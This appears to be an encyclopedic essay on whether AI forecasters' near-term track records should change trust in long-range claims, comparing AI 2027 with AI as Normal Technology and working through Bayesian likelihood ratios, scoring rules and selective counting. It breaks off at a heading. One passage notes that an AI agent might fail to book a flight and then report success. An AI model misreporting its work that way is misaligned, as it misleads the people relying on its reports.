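# Whether near-term AI forecasting records should shift trust in long-range AI claims

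## The rival views and the argument from track records

AI forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach particular abilities and what will then happen to the economy and society. Some forecasts cover months or a few years, and anyone can check them, such as whether a model will reach a certain score by December or whether a company will finish a data centre of a certain size. Others concern unprecedented events, such as the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Near-term events cannot settle such long-range claims. Since 2025, people on opposite sides of the debate have still cited their track records, meaning their past predictions, both right and wrong, as a reason to believe their long-range claims.

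### Two documents of April 2025, and a third view

*AI 2027*, by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, is a scenario that gives dates for advances in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in livelier prose. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In the text Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, so one week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. Its successor triples the pace in January 2027. The authors now call this factor AI R&D uplift. Better AI does better research, which produces better AI, and over the course of 2027 the systems overtake all humans at all tasks. The story reflects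 a long-range claim, the fast view, that AI will automate AI research within roughly a decade and that superintelligence will follow soon after.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, appeared on 15 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They offer their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Only the prediction can have a track record, because events cannot make a prescription true or false.

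The essay *AI as Normal Technology* takes the gradual view, predicting that AI's effects will spread over decades even if capabilities rise quickly. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: researchers improve the methods, developers turn them into products, early adopters learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a more capable model does not remove most of them. A later guide to the essay, published in the two authors' newsletter of the same name, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious.

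A third position, the plateau view, holds that current methods will stall well short of human-level ability. Its best-known proponents are Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks trained on examples do not reason reliably. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, argues that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world behaves. Both allow that other methods might succeed. Kokotajlo largely dismisses the plateau view, remarking in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that deep learning has smashed through every wall it has hit. But he takes two of the alleged limits seriously: current models do not keep learning from experience once training ends, and they need far more data than a person does.

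Narayanan and Kapoor object to the common confusion of the gradual view with the plateau view. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if technical progress is rapid, so they think neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a limit to that insulation from technical news. Their Asterisk essay with three of the AI 2027 authors, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, discusses "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. If companies develop and deploy such systems within the next decade, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed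 or stopped being useful. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. Technical results can therefore count against the gradual view if they come close enough to those conditions, but higher benchmark scores don't count against it.

### Arrival, takeoff and social change

People use "fast" and "slow" for three different quantities without distinguishing them. Arrival is the date when AI reaches some milestone. Takeoff is the time from that milestone to superintelligence. Social change is how quickly work, institutions and daily life change in response.

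The AI Futures Project forecasts arrival and takeoff separately, using defined milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This choice is hypothetical, so the milestone could be reached without any engineer losing a job. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's working definition of AGI, equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. To make this testable in principle, the group asks whether the system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States if it were given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Superintelligence is a further milestone, which requires the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap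 between the best humans and the median professional.

A person can expect fast progress on one of the three quantities and slow progress on another. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they also expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They reject the mechanism behind takeoff because they think the obstacles to building and deploying very powerful AI lie outside the system, in the need for real-world data and experience, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

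In the joint essay, the AI 2027 team agrees that before strong AGI, industries will hand over tasks to AI gradually, as each comes to trust the systems and builds workflows around them. The team expects a break from this gradual pace later, when AI fully automates AI research.

The arrival date also doesn't settle the speed of takeoff, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, are unsure how the two are related. Their model links early arrival to fast takeoff. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that if coding were fully automated within a year, getting there would have taken relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, and the rest of the way would probably take little too. Kokotajlo suspects that late arrival may instead bring the faster takeoff, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then and the first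 system to cross the threshold could improve extremely quickly. Someone who shares that suspicion might put the Automated Coder in the 2040s and still expect superintelligence only months later. Lifland gave a median of two years between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, with about a 20% chance of more than ten.

A forecaster's track record can be good on one quantity and bad on another. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but judge that its social predictions were, on the whole, in the wrong direction.

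### Credence, median date and modal year

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who forecasts a milestone usually spreads credence over many years, so a single date only summarises that spread. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The modal year is the year in which the forecaster thinks the event is most likely to happen.

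The most likely single year in a forecast can come years before the median if the forecast has a long tail of later dates, as Lifland's did in December 2025. He gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance only by 2085. (These numbers are out of date and serve here as an illustration.) The tail was long partly because he expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow in the 2030s if AGI had not come by then.

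The title *AI 2027* refers to a year close to the mode of the team's forecasts. According to Lifland, everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or near it. Asterisk gives their medians for strong AGI at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. Newspapers have confused the mode with the medians. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project complains that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others compared the old modal year with a newer date calculated from median settings, which exaggerates how far the forecasts had moved. The team's dates have since moved in both directions. By 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate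 slowdown.

Anyone who grades such forecasts has to know which kind of date each one uses. A forecaster with a median of 2031 gives at least even odds that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2030, so an uneventful 2027 is hardly a failed prediction for that forecaster, even if the scenario has 2027 in its title.

The median of a total can also differ from the sum of the medians of its parts. Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and for TED-AI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about a year and a quarter. The wait for the Automated Coder and the wait from then to TED-AI both have a long tail of late outcomes, so the median of the total wait is later than the sum of the two medians.

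### The argument in four premises

The appeal to a track record seldom comes with its steps written out. They are these:

1. *The side's near-term predictions came true more often than its rival's.* This fails if graders read vague wording generously, or if the rival made too few dated predictions for a comparison.
2. *Those outcomes were likelier on its view than on the rival's.* This fails if both sides expected the same thing, since a shared success cannot favour either of them.
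3. *The predictions counted are a fair and independent sample.* This fails if supporters quote the hits and forget the misses, or if a dozen predictions all rest on one trend and so amount to little more than one.
4. *What made the predictions accurate also bears on the long-range claim.* This fails if the forecaster succeeded by a method, such as extending a straight line for two years, that is no guide to the more distant events.

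If all four hold, credence in the side's long-range claim should rise. By how much, the premises do not say.

The first premise is hard to apply to these rivals because one side has made fewer predictions that can be graded. AI 2027 contains dozens of dated statements. When the AI 2027 team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They also decline, defensibly, to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045, because they consider the exercise meaningful only within the other side's worldview.

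On the fourth premise, AI 2027 distinguishes between its forecasts before and after the end of 2026. The earlier forecasts rely heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores in a straight line. From 2027 onwards, the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which AI 2027 calls "inherently much less predictable", and it describes a pace up to about five times slower or faster than the one depicted as plausible. Scoring the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 therefore mainly tests the extended trends. Testing the feedback loop, on which the fast view most depends, would require evidence about the loop itself, such as measurements of how much AI already accelerates research.

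### Events as evidence, and scores as evidence

A track record can support greater trust in two ways, and people who cite a record often don't say which one they have in mind.

One route treats the events as evidence about the world. If AI coding agents improve about as quickly as AI 2027 depicted, even a reader who had never heard of the scenario could learn something from that improvement about how AI progress works, whoever predicted it. Kokotajlo describes a procedure of this type in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He writes down a concrete trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it and at what speed, and then shifts his forecast earlier or later to match. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo call the grading exercise an additional method of forecasting AI timelines.

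Critics can use the same kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than the AI 2027 scenario implied, and that people should revise their expectations. Naam also grants that the forecasters have in many cases been "stunningly accurate", which is consistent with his view that the newest events count against their forecast.

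The other route treats the score as evidence about the forecaster. Someone who has often been right about things we can check may deserve more trust about things we can't. AI 2027 appeals to this reasoning in its summary, which lists "previous forecasting successes" among the grounds for the scenario, and in its author biographies, which mention that Kokotajlo's earlier AI predictions have held up well and that Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Kokotajlo also applies the reasoning to himself. In December 2025, his intuition pointed to an earlier Automated Coder than his group's model did. He mostly deferred to the model but gave his intuition some weight because it had "worked pretty well over the years".

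Reasoning from events depends almost entirely on whether the rival views implied different outcomes. Reasoning from a forecaster's score requires the complete list of predictions, including failures, and a reason to think that short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts. A reader who uses both has to avoid counting one event twice. If rapid progress in coding has already raised her credence in the fast view, the fact that Kokotajlo predicted that progress gives her further reason to believe the view only to the extent that his long-range forecast draws on something besides the coding trend.

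## How much a hit or a miss should change a credence

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the credence that it is true divided by the credence that it is false, so a credence of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one turns them back into a credence. In this form the rule is:

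posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a person's odds before learning an outcome, and the posterior odds are the odds they should have afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the outcome if one view is true, divided by its probability if the rival view is true. A ratio above 1 favours the first view, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

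Take a reader with a credence of 20% in the fast view and 80% in the gradual view. A prediction comes true that had a probability of 0.9 if the fast view is right and 0.8 if the gradual view is right. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Her odds on the fast view rise from 0.25 to about 0.28, and her credence rises from 20% to 22%. (The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrations, not anyone's published forecasts.)

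Alan Turing used the same ratio in 1941 to help break German naval codes, and called it the "factor". His colleague I. J. Good (1985), in *Weight of Evidence*, uses the logarithm of the factor so that evidence can be combined by adding instead of multiplying. Turing's unit was the deciban, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. Good thinks that one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. The hit in the example is worth half a deciban, so by Good's estimate most people would not notice it as evidence.

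Good also explains why a change in percentage points is a bad measure of evidence. A rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 75% to 100% are both 25 points, but the first requires a likelihood ratio of 3 and the second requires proof.

People with very different starting points can agree on a likelihood ratio. If a record has a ratio of 3, someone who began at 2% should move to about 6%, and someone who began at 60% should move to about 82%. Some philosophers and statisticians want to measure evidence by the ratio alone, without prior odds. They rely on the law of likelihood, under which data support one hypothesis over another whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, credits this law to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who later came to doubt that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application. For anyone who has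 prior odds, a ratio of 3 triples them whatever the subject. But a small error in the inputs can change one ratio of 3 much more than another, and small errors are easy to make with AI forecasts.

### Why the number of hits is a poor measure

A count of hits leaves out how probable each hit was under the rival view. The table below starts from a credence of 20% in the fast view. A "safe" prediction has a 0.9 probability of coming true under the fast view and 0.8 under the gradual view, and a "bold" one has 0.6 and 0.2. Except in the last row, the predictions are independent given either view, meaning that one result would not change the probability of the next.

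| Outcome | Likelihood ratio | Credence in the fast view afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One safe hit | 1.125 | 22% |
| One safe miss | 0.5 | 11% |
| Ten safe hits | 3.2 | 45% |
| Nine safe hits and one miss | 1.4 | 27% |
| Eight safe hits and two misses | 0.64 | 14% |
| One bold hit | 3 | 43% |
| Ten safe hits with a single common cause | 1.125 | 22% |

Ten independent safe hits, each multiplying the odds by 1.125, together multiply them by about 3.2, little more than one bold hit does. A safe miss has a probability of 0.1 under the fast view and 0.2 under the gradual view, so it halves the odds, and making up for it takes about six more safe hits. A record of eight safe hits out of ten therefore counts against the fast view, which implied about nine.

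A miss on the bold prediction would have a probability of 0.4 under the fast view and 0.8 under the gradual view, so it would also halve the odds. A miss on either kind of prediction therefore has the same effect, but a bold hit triples the odds, while a safe hit raises them by an eighth. Someone who wants to know which view is right should look for discriminating predictions, whose outcomes have clearly different probabilities under the rival views. Many forecasts that something will not happen by a near date are safe ones.

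Results on ten safe questions can easily favour the wrong view, even if the grading is fair. If the fast view is true, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of the ten predictions fail, which favours the gradual view. If the gradual view is true, there is about a 38% chance of nine or ten hits, which favours the fast view.

Turing proved a more general result about misleading evidence, which Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, calls "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". When many small independent weights of evidence add up, the standard deviation of the total in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. In an example from Good's earlier survey, evidence worth 16 decibans on average, a likelihood ratio of 40, has one chance in six of coming out below 4 decibans, a ratio of 2.5. Turing also showed that the average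 likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis, against the true one, is 1. A false view can therefore reach a ratio of 10 at most one time in ten, provided that nobody has tampered with the record.

### From log scores to likelihood ratios

Some forecasting tournaments already compute something close to a likelihood ratio. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score, while Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score. The log score is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of about 0.11, and one who gave it 0.2 has a penalty of about 1.61.

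Suppose that side A and side B answer the same questions. Side A gives the probabilities a₁, a₂ and so on to the outcomes that occur, and side B gives b₁, b₂ and so on. The link to the likelihood ratio takes four steps:

1. The probability of the whole series of outcomes is a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ on side A's forecasts, and b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ on side B's.
2. The likelihood ratio for the whole series is side A's product divided by side B's.
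3. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the ratio is (log a₁ + … + log aₙ) − (log b₁ + … + log bₙ).
4. Each sum in brackets is that side's total penalty with the sign reversed. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore side B's total penalty minus side A's.

Over ten safe hits, the side that said 0.9 gets a total penalty of 1.05 and the side that said 0.8 gets 2.23. The difference is 1.18, and e^1.18 is about 3.2, the ratio in the table.

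Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, interpret the comparison of statistical models in the same way. They also state the condition that step 1 requires, that each probability be conditional on the earlier outcomes. So a₂ must be the probability that side A would give to the second outcome after learning the first, and so on.

The Brier score has no such link to the odds. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose side A gave probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 to what happened on two questions, and side B gave 0.1 and 0.5. Side A has the lower, and so better, Brier total, 0.99 against 1.06. But the likelihood ratio is (0.01/0.1) × (0.9/0.5), or 0.18, which favours side B by more than five to one. The Brier score barely distinguishes a 1% forecast from a 10% forecast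 when the event happens, although the second made the event ten times likelier. *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* (2015) raises a similar worry about another alternative to the log score. If two models start with equal odds, preferring the one with the better log score is the correct Bayesian choice, but the comment finds no principled reason to treat a lead on the alternative score the same way.

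Even a log score compares forecasters' published probabilities, which usually average the predictions of different views, weighted by the forecaster's credence in each. Someone with 50% credence in each of two views, who thinks an outcome has a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.6 under the other, should publish 0.75. If Kokotajlo and Narayanan both answered a hundred questions, the difference in their log scores would give the likelihood ratio between their sets of answers. This would equal the likelihood ratio between the fast view and the gradual view only if each had answered as though his own view were certainly true.

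### Correlated questions

The last row of the table covers ten predictions that share a single cause. All ten come true if the next generation of models is good, and all ten fail if it is not. The probability of a good generation is 0.9 under the fast view and 0.8 under the gradual view. After the first hit, the other nine are certain under either view, so each has a ratio of 1. The ten hits together therefore raise the reader's credence only as much as one hit would, to 22% instead of 45%.

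Adding up log scores would miss this if both sides had written down all their probabilities on the same day. The totals for ten entries of 0.9 against ten of 0.8 would suggest a ratio of 3.2, but that is right only if both sides can revise their remaining answers after each result. A scenario published on a single date doesn't allow such revisions.

Most real cases lie in between. If the first hit raised the probability of each later hit to 0.98 under the fast view and 0.96 under the gradual view, ten hits would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.35 and raise a 20% credence in the fast view to 25%. Many AI predictions are probably related in this way, because scores on coding tests, the length of task a model can complete and AI companies' revenue all depend partly on how good the newest models are. AI 2027's early forecasts mostly extend a few trends, so a reader who treats several dozen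 of them as independent will overstate their weight. A rough correction is to sort the predictions by what drives them and count each group as one or two results.

Correlation between predictions can also make a record stronger evidence. Suppose two sides both give each of ten predictions a probability of 0.8. One side thinks a single trend drives them all, so they will succeed or fail together, and the other thinks they are independent. If all ten succeed, the outcome had a probability of 0.8 for the first side and about 0.11 for the second, a ratio of roughly 7.5, even though the sides agreed on each prediction. Nine hits and one miss would refute the single-trend view in this strict form. Sides that disagree about how developments in AI are linked can therefore learn things from the pattern of results that they couldn't learn from each result alone.

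The starting credence can overlap with the evidence too. Good (2003) warns jurors not to raise their initial odds of guilt because the accused is in the dock. The trial will present the reasons the accused is there, so the jurors would be using the same evidence twice. When calculated properly, the weight of evidence that has already been used is zero. A reader whose starting 20% already reflects recent progress in AI coding would likewise be counting that progress twice by updating on it again.

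### A third hypothesis

A likelihood ratio compares only two views, and both may be wrong. Good (2003) describes weights of evidence as mainly a way to decide between pairs of hypotheses. He adds that if the evidence strongly favors guilt over innocence, a court can then consider whether someone framed the accused.

A third view is that AI progress follows recent trends closely until about 2028 and then slows, because companies can no longer increase their spending on computing power at the same rate. Someone who holds this view might be even more confident than the AI 2027 team that the near-term trends will continue. Suppose that each of ten independent safe predictions has a probability of 0.98 under this view. The reader starts with credences of 20% in the fast view, 50% in the gradual view and 30% in the trend-then-slowdown view, and all ten predictions come true. She updates by multiplying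 each credence by the probability of the ten hits under that view, then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1.

| View | Credence before | Probability of ten hits | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast view | 20% | 0.35 | 19% |
| Gradual view | 50% | 0.11 | 15% |
| Trend, then slowdown | 30% | 0.82 | 67% |

The record favors the fast view over the gradual view by 3.2 to 1, yet the reader's credence in the fast view has fallen slightly. That fall depends on the 0.98 probability of the hits under the third view and on its generous 30% starting credence. But even if that probability were only 0.9, as it is under the fast view, the likelihood ratio between those two views would be 1, and no number of such hits would change the odds between them. A near-term record can thus eliminate slow-progress versions of the gradual view without showing that superintelligence will follow.

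### Selective counting

Suppose a forecaster made twenty independent safe predictions, of which sixteen came true and four failed. The likelihood ratio for the whole record is about 0.41, which lowers a reader's credence in the fast view from 20% to 9%. If a supporter lists only ten of the sixteen hits, a reader who mistakes that list for the whole record would instead go from 20% to 45%.

The mistake is to calculate the probability of the wrong event. The reader has learned that a supporter could find ten hits to list. With twenty predictions, the probability of at least ten hits is above 99.9% under both views, so the likelihood ratio for the list is practically 1. All the remaining evidence is in the ten predictions the supporter left out. People can list predictions selectively without meaning to, since a striking success is easier to remember than a prediction that expired unnoticed.

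Statisticians disagree about how much it matters that a result was selected. Steven Goodman argued in 1999 that correcting a measure of evidence for the number of tests or looks at the data "defies scientific sense", because the correction has nothing to do with the data. His position follows from the likelihood principle, under which only the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis matters. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo replies in *philosophy laden meta statistics* (2016) that the number of looks has a lot to do with the data for frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would mislead.

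The dispute is narrower for track records than it sounds. A complete record gives the same likelihood ratio however many times someone has looked at it. But if someone has filtered the record, the filtering is part of how the record arose and changes the probability of the data, so even a follower of Goodman has to allow for it.

People also select forecasters after the results are known. If a thousand people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right. A journalist looking for a successful forecaster will probably find that person, and readers of the profile won't learn about the other 999. The perfect score is still evidence of skill over luck, but the prior odds that a randomly chosen guesser has much skill should be low.

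A document with a fixed date and text, such as AI 2027, makes it harder to leave out predictions that failed. Graders still have to decide which sentences count as predictions, and they may disagree about whether to include background details or events at a fictional company.

### When nobody stated a probability

This arithmetic needs probabilities, which pundits and scenario writers rarely give. They describe an event in a certain month without saying how likely it is, or predict gradual change without giving the chance of a sudden jump. Critics can therefore fairly object that the 0.9 and the 0.8 are invented, and that a partisan can pick numbers to get whatever ratio they want.

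Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, and a person can sometimes judge that ratio without knowing either probability. Good makes this point about trials in his 1985 survey. Any exact set of clues is very improbable whether or not the accused is guilty, but a juror may still be able to say that guilt makes the clues ten times more likely. In a Durham University thesis, Huang defends the law of likelihood for fields in which researchers can compare likelihoods only imprecisely, using the example of linguists who reconstruct the sounds of lost languages.

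Ranges represent uncertainty better than single numbers and show which conclusions depend on a guess. The next table again starts from 20% and changes only the probability under the gradual view, by five percentage points each way.

| Record | Five points higher | As first stated | Five points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent hits, 0.9 against 0.8 | ratio 1.8, credence 31% | ratio 3.2, credence 45% | ratio 6.2, credence 61% |
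| One hit, 0.6 against 0.2 | ratio 2.4, credence 38% | ratio 3, credence 43% | ratio 4, credence 50% |

The two records looked about equally strong, but the ten safe hits are much more sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. Few people could say whether an outcome is 80% or 85% likely on the gradual view, and over ten questions that difference nearly halves the ratio. The result of one question on which the two sides clearly disagree is therefore stronger evidence than its ratio alone suggests.

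Good (2003) proposes a way to add up vague judgements. For each weight of evidence, a person names a middle value and a range that has an even chance of containing the true value, then treats the uncertainty as a bell curve. For example, four pieces of evidence might each be worth 2 decibans, with an even chance that the true value lies between 1 and 3. The total is 8 decibans, a ratio of about 6. If the errors in the four judgements are independent, they partly cancel, and the even-chance range for the total is 6 to 10 decibans, or ratios of 4 to 10. A reader who began at 20% would end between 50% and 71%. But a person who overrates one piece of evidence for the fast view may well overrate the others too. If all four errors are the same, the range widens to ratios of about 2.5 to 16, and the reader would end between 39% and 80%.

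Partisans also have less freedom to pick favorable probabilities than the objection implies. Under any one view, the probabilities of a hit and a miss can't both be high, since they must sum to 1. Someone who claims after a success that the gradual view made it 90% likely must accept that failure had only a 10% chance under that view. A failure would then have counted heavily against the gradual view if the rival view had made failure likely.

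Ranges still leave open what a broad view implies. In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), Mayo notes that Royall, one of the law's main defenders, generally restricts it to simple hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to each outcome. The gradual view is not simple in this sense. One version combines rapid technical progress with slow economic change, and another has slower technical progress as well. If the first version makes a benchmark result 85% likely and the second makes it 50% likely, the probability under the gradual view depends on the weight given to each. Weights of 80% and 20% give 78%, and equal weights give about 68%. Dawid and Musio average in the same way within each of their statistical models, and they acknowledge that the result depends on the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably put most of the weight on the first version, while a critic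 might insist on equal weights because many of the view's supporters also expected slow technical progress.

Hindsight is harder to deal with. Once people know an outcome, they tend to think their own view had implied it all along, and this biases any range they estimate afterwards. Both sides can avoid the problem by writing down their probabilities before the event, but they did so for few of the outcomes of 2025 and 2026. For the rest, a reader can ask someone who holds the rival view for its probabilities. If both sides' ranges for the likelihood ratio lie above 1, the direction of the update is fairly secure, even though its size is not. If one side's range lies above 1 and the other's lies below, the outcome should change the reader's credence very little until someone finds an earlier statement that shows what each side expected.

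## Predictions that both sides made

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on how far AI might automate AI research. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Sayash Kapoor both attended. They later recalled in Asterisk that participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and that everyone was surprised to find none.

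Comparing track records can change the odds between two views only if the views gave different probabilities to the same outcome. Workshop participants wanted to find such outcomes and could question members of the rival camp, but they couldn't name one on which the two sides firmly disagreed.

### Why the workshop found no test

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the models of automation that participants in a day-and-a-half workshop had in mind. In one model, AI at first speeds up research by perhaps 20%, then takes over more of the work until research runs ten, a hundred and finally a thousand times faster. In a variant, the process fizzles out because each round of research yields too little improvement to drive the next.

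Another model relies on Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the parts of a process nobody can speed up limit the pace of the whole. If AI did four fifths of a project instantly and people needed as long as before for the rest, the project would go five times faster, and better AI for the first four fifths would add nothing. In an "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI cannot yet do.

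All these models begin with AI doing a growing share of the coding, so growth in that share can't show which of them is right. Toner and colleagues conclude that evidence will do little to settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain an unwelcome result as temporary. When AI systems struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools and think developers will soon fix them. When AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect fast progress think the rest will follow. Those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

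Measurements may also arrive too late to help. Toner and colleagues describe research work as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, having ideas, and setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for having ideas or setting strategy, and they warn that evidence of progress on these may appear only shortly before full automation.

### The joint essay's forecasts

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who had also been at the workshop, brought the two sides together and drafted the Asterisk essay, which appeared in November 2025. In it, both sides agreed it was possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought the same could happen on all three versions of the puzzle benchmark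 ARC-AGI.

Neither side would be very surprised if AI systems at the end of 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't book a flight to London by accident. An AI agent might get lost on the website, book nothing and then report success.

Both sides also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely". Their median forecasts for strong AGI at the time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

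Much of this is too cautious to count towards anyone's record. No outcome could refute a forecast that something is "possible", or a statement that nobody would be very surprised. The wording can also hide a real difference in probabilities. The AI 2027 team thought developers would plausibly fix failures like the one with the flight to Paris within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. Suppose the fast view implies a 35% chance of reliable booking by the end of 2029 and the gradual view a 10% chance. (These numbers are illustrative, like the other probabilities given to the views below.) Both sides could truthfully say that failure wouldn't surprise them. Yet the likelihood ratio of the fast view to the gradual view would be 3.5 for success and about 0.72 for failure. The workshop looked for strongly held disagreements, so it would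 miss a gap like this, where neither side is very confident.

The two sides have since lost some of their common ground. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its median dates for TED-AI, a milestone close to strong AGI, earlier by about a year and a half. That shift would move a median of 2030 to near the start of 2029, so Kokotajlo could hardly have signed the same statement again.

The joint essay also said that AI before strong AGI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". Six months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. They found the claim misleading in several ways; for example, the prompt was many thousands of lines long. But they still counted the experiment as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks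 for very long periods with little or no human help.

The forecast about new science may be wrong too. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra revisits her January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Amid news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that the prediction had failed, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous. If the shared forecasts fail, both sides will have been wrong, but the failures could still favor one side over the other. Two views may both call an event unlikely, with one giving it 20% and the other 10%. If the event happens, it favors the first view by a ratio of 2.

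### Two easy hits for AI 2027

AI 2027 predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would be impressive in theory and in hand-picked examples but unreliable in practice, and that social media would be full of stories about bungled tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo grade this prediction as "broadly accurate" and add that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than they expected.

The gradual view also predicts a gap between demonstrations and dependable use, and implies that it will last for years. If this outcome had a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 under the fast view and 0.95 under the gradual view, the likelihood ratio of fast to gradual is between 0.9 and 1. The correct forecast therefore doesn't support the fast view over the gradual view, and may slightly favour the gradual view. The same is largely true of AI 2027's forecast that agents for everyday errands would struggle to find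 widespread use. Lifland and Kokotajlo mark it as correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor's theory also predicts slow adoption of capable products.

Another passage says that companies train a model first to predict internet text, then to follow instructions, and finally to follow a written specification of how it should behave. Lifland and Kokotajlo comment that all this was already true when they published and that the prediction "was an easy one". It could have failed only if AI companies had abandoned their training methods within months, which was unlikely on any view. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, both for comparing the views and for comparing the forecasters.

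Other qualitative forecasts could more easily have failed, and some did. AI 2027 put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind in late 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the leading American company was at most two months ahead. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project called the scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", "very on-point". It called the mid-2026 section "more of a miss" because China's government had apparently not consolidated the country's AI projects.

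These two misses are barely relevant to the fast view. AI could automate AI research whether the leading company is two months ahead or nine, and whatever the Chinese government does. So counting qualitative hits and misses can make a scenario look better or worse without changing how likely its central claim is. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace, but they estimated that measured progress that year was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario depicted.

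### The AI Digest survey

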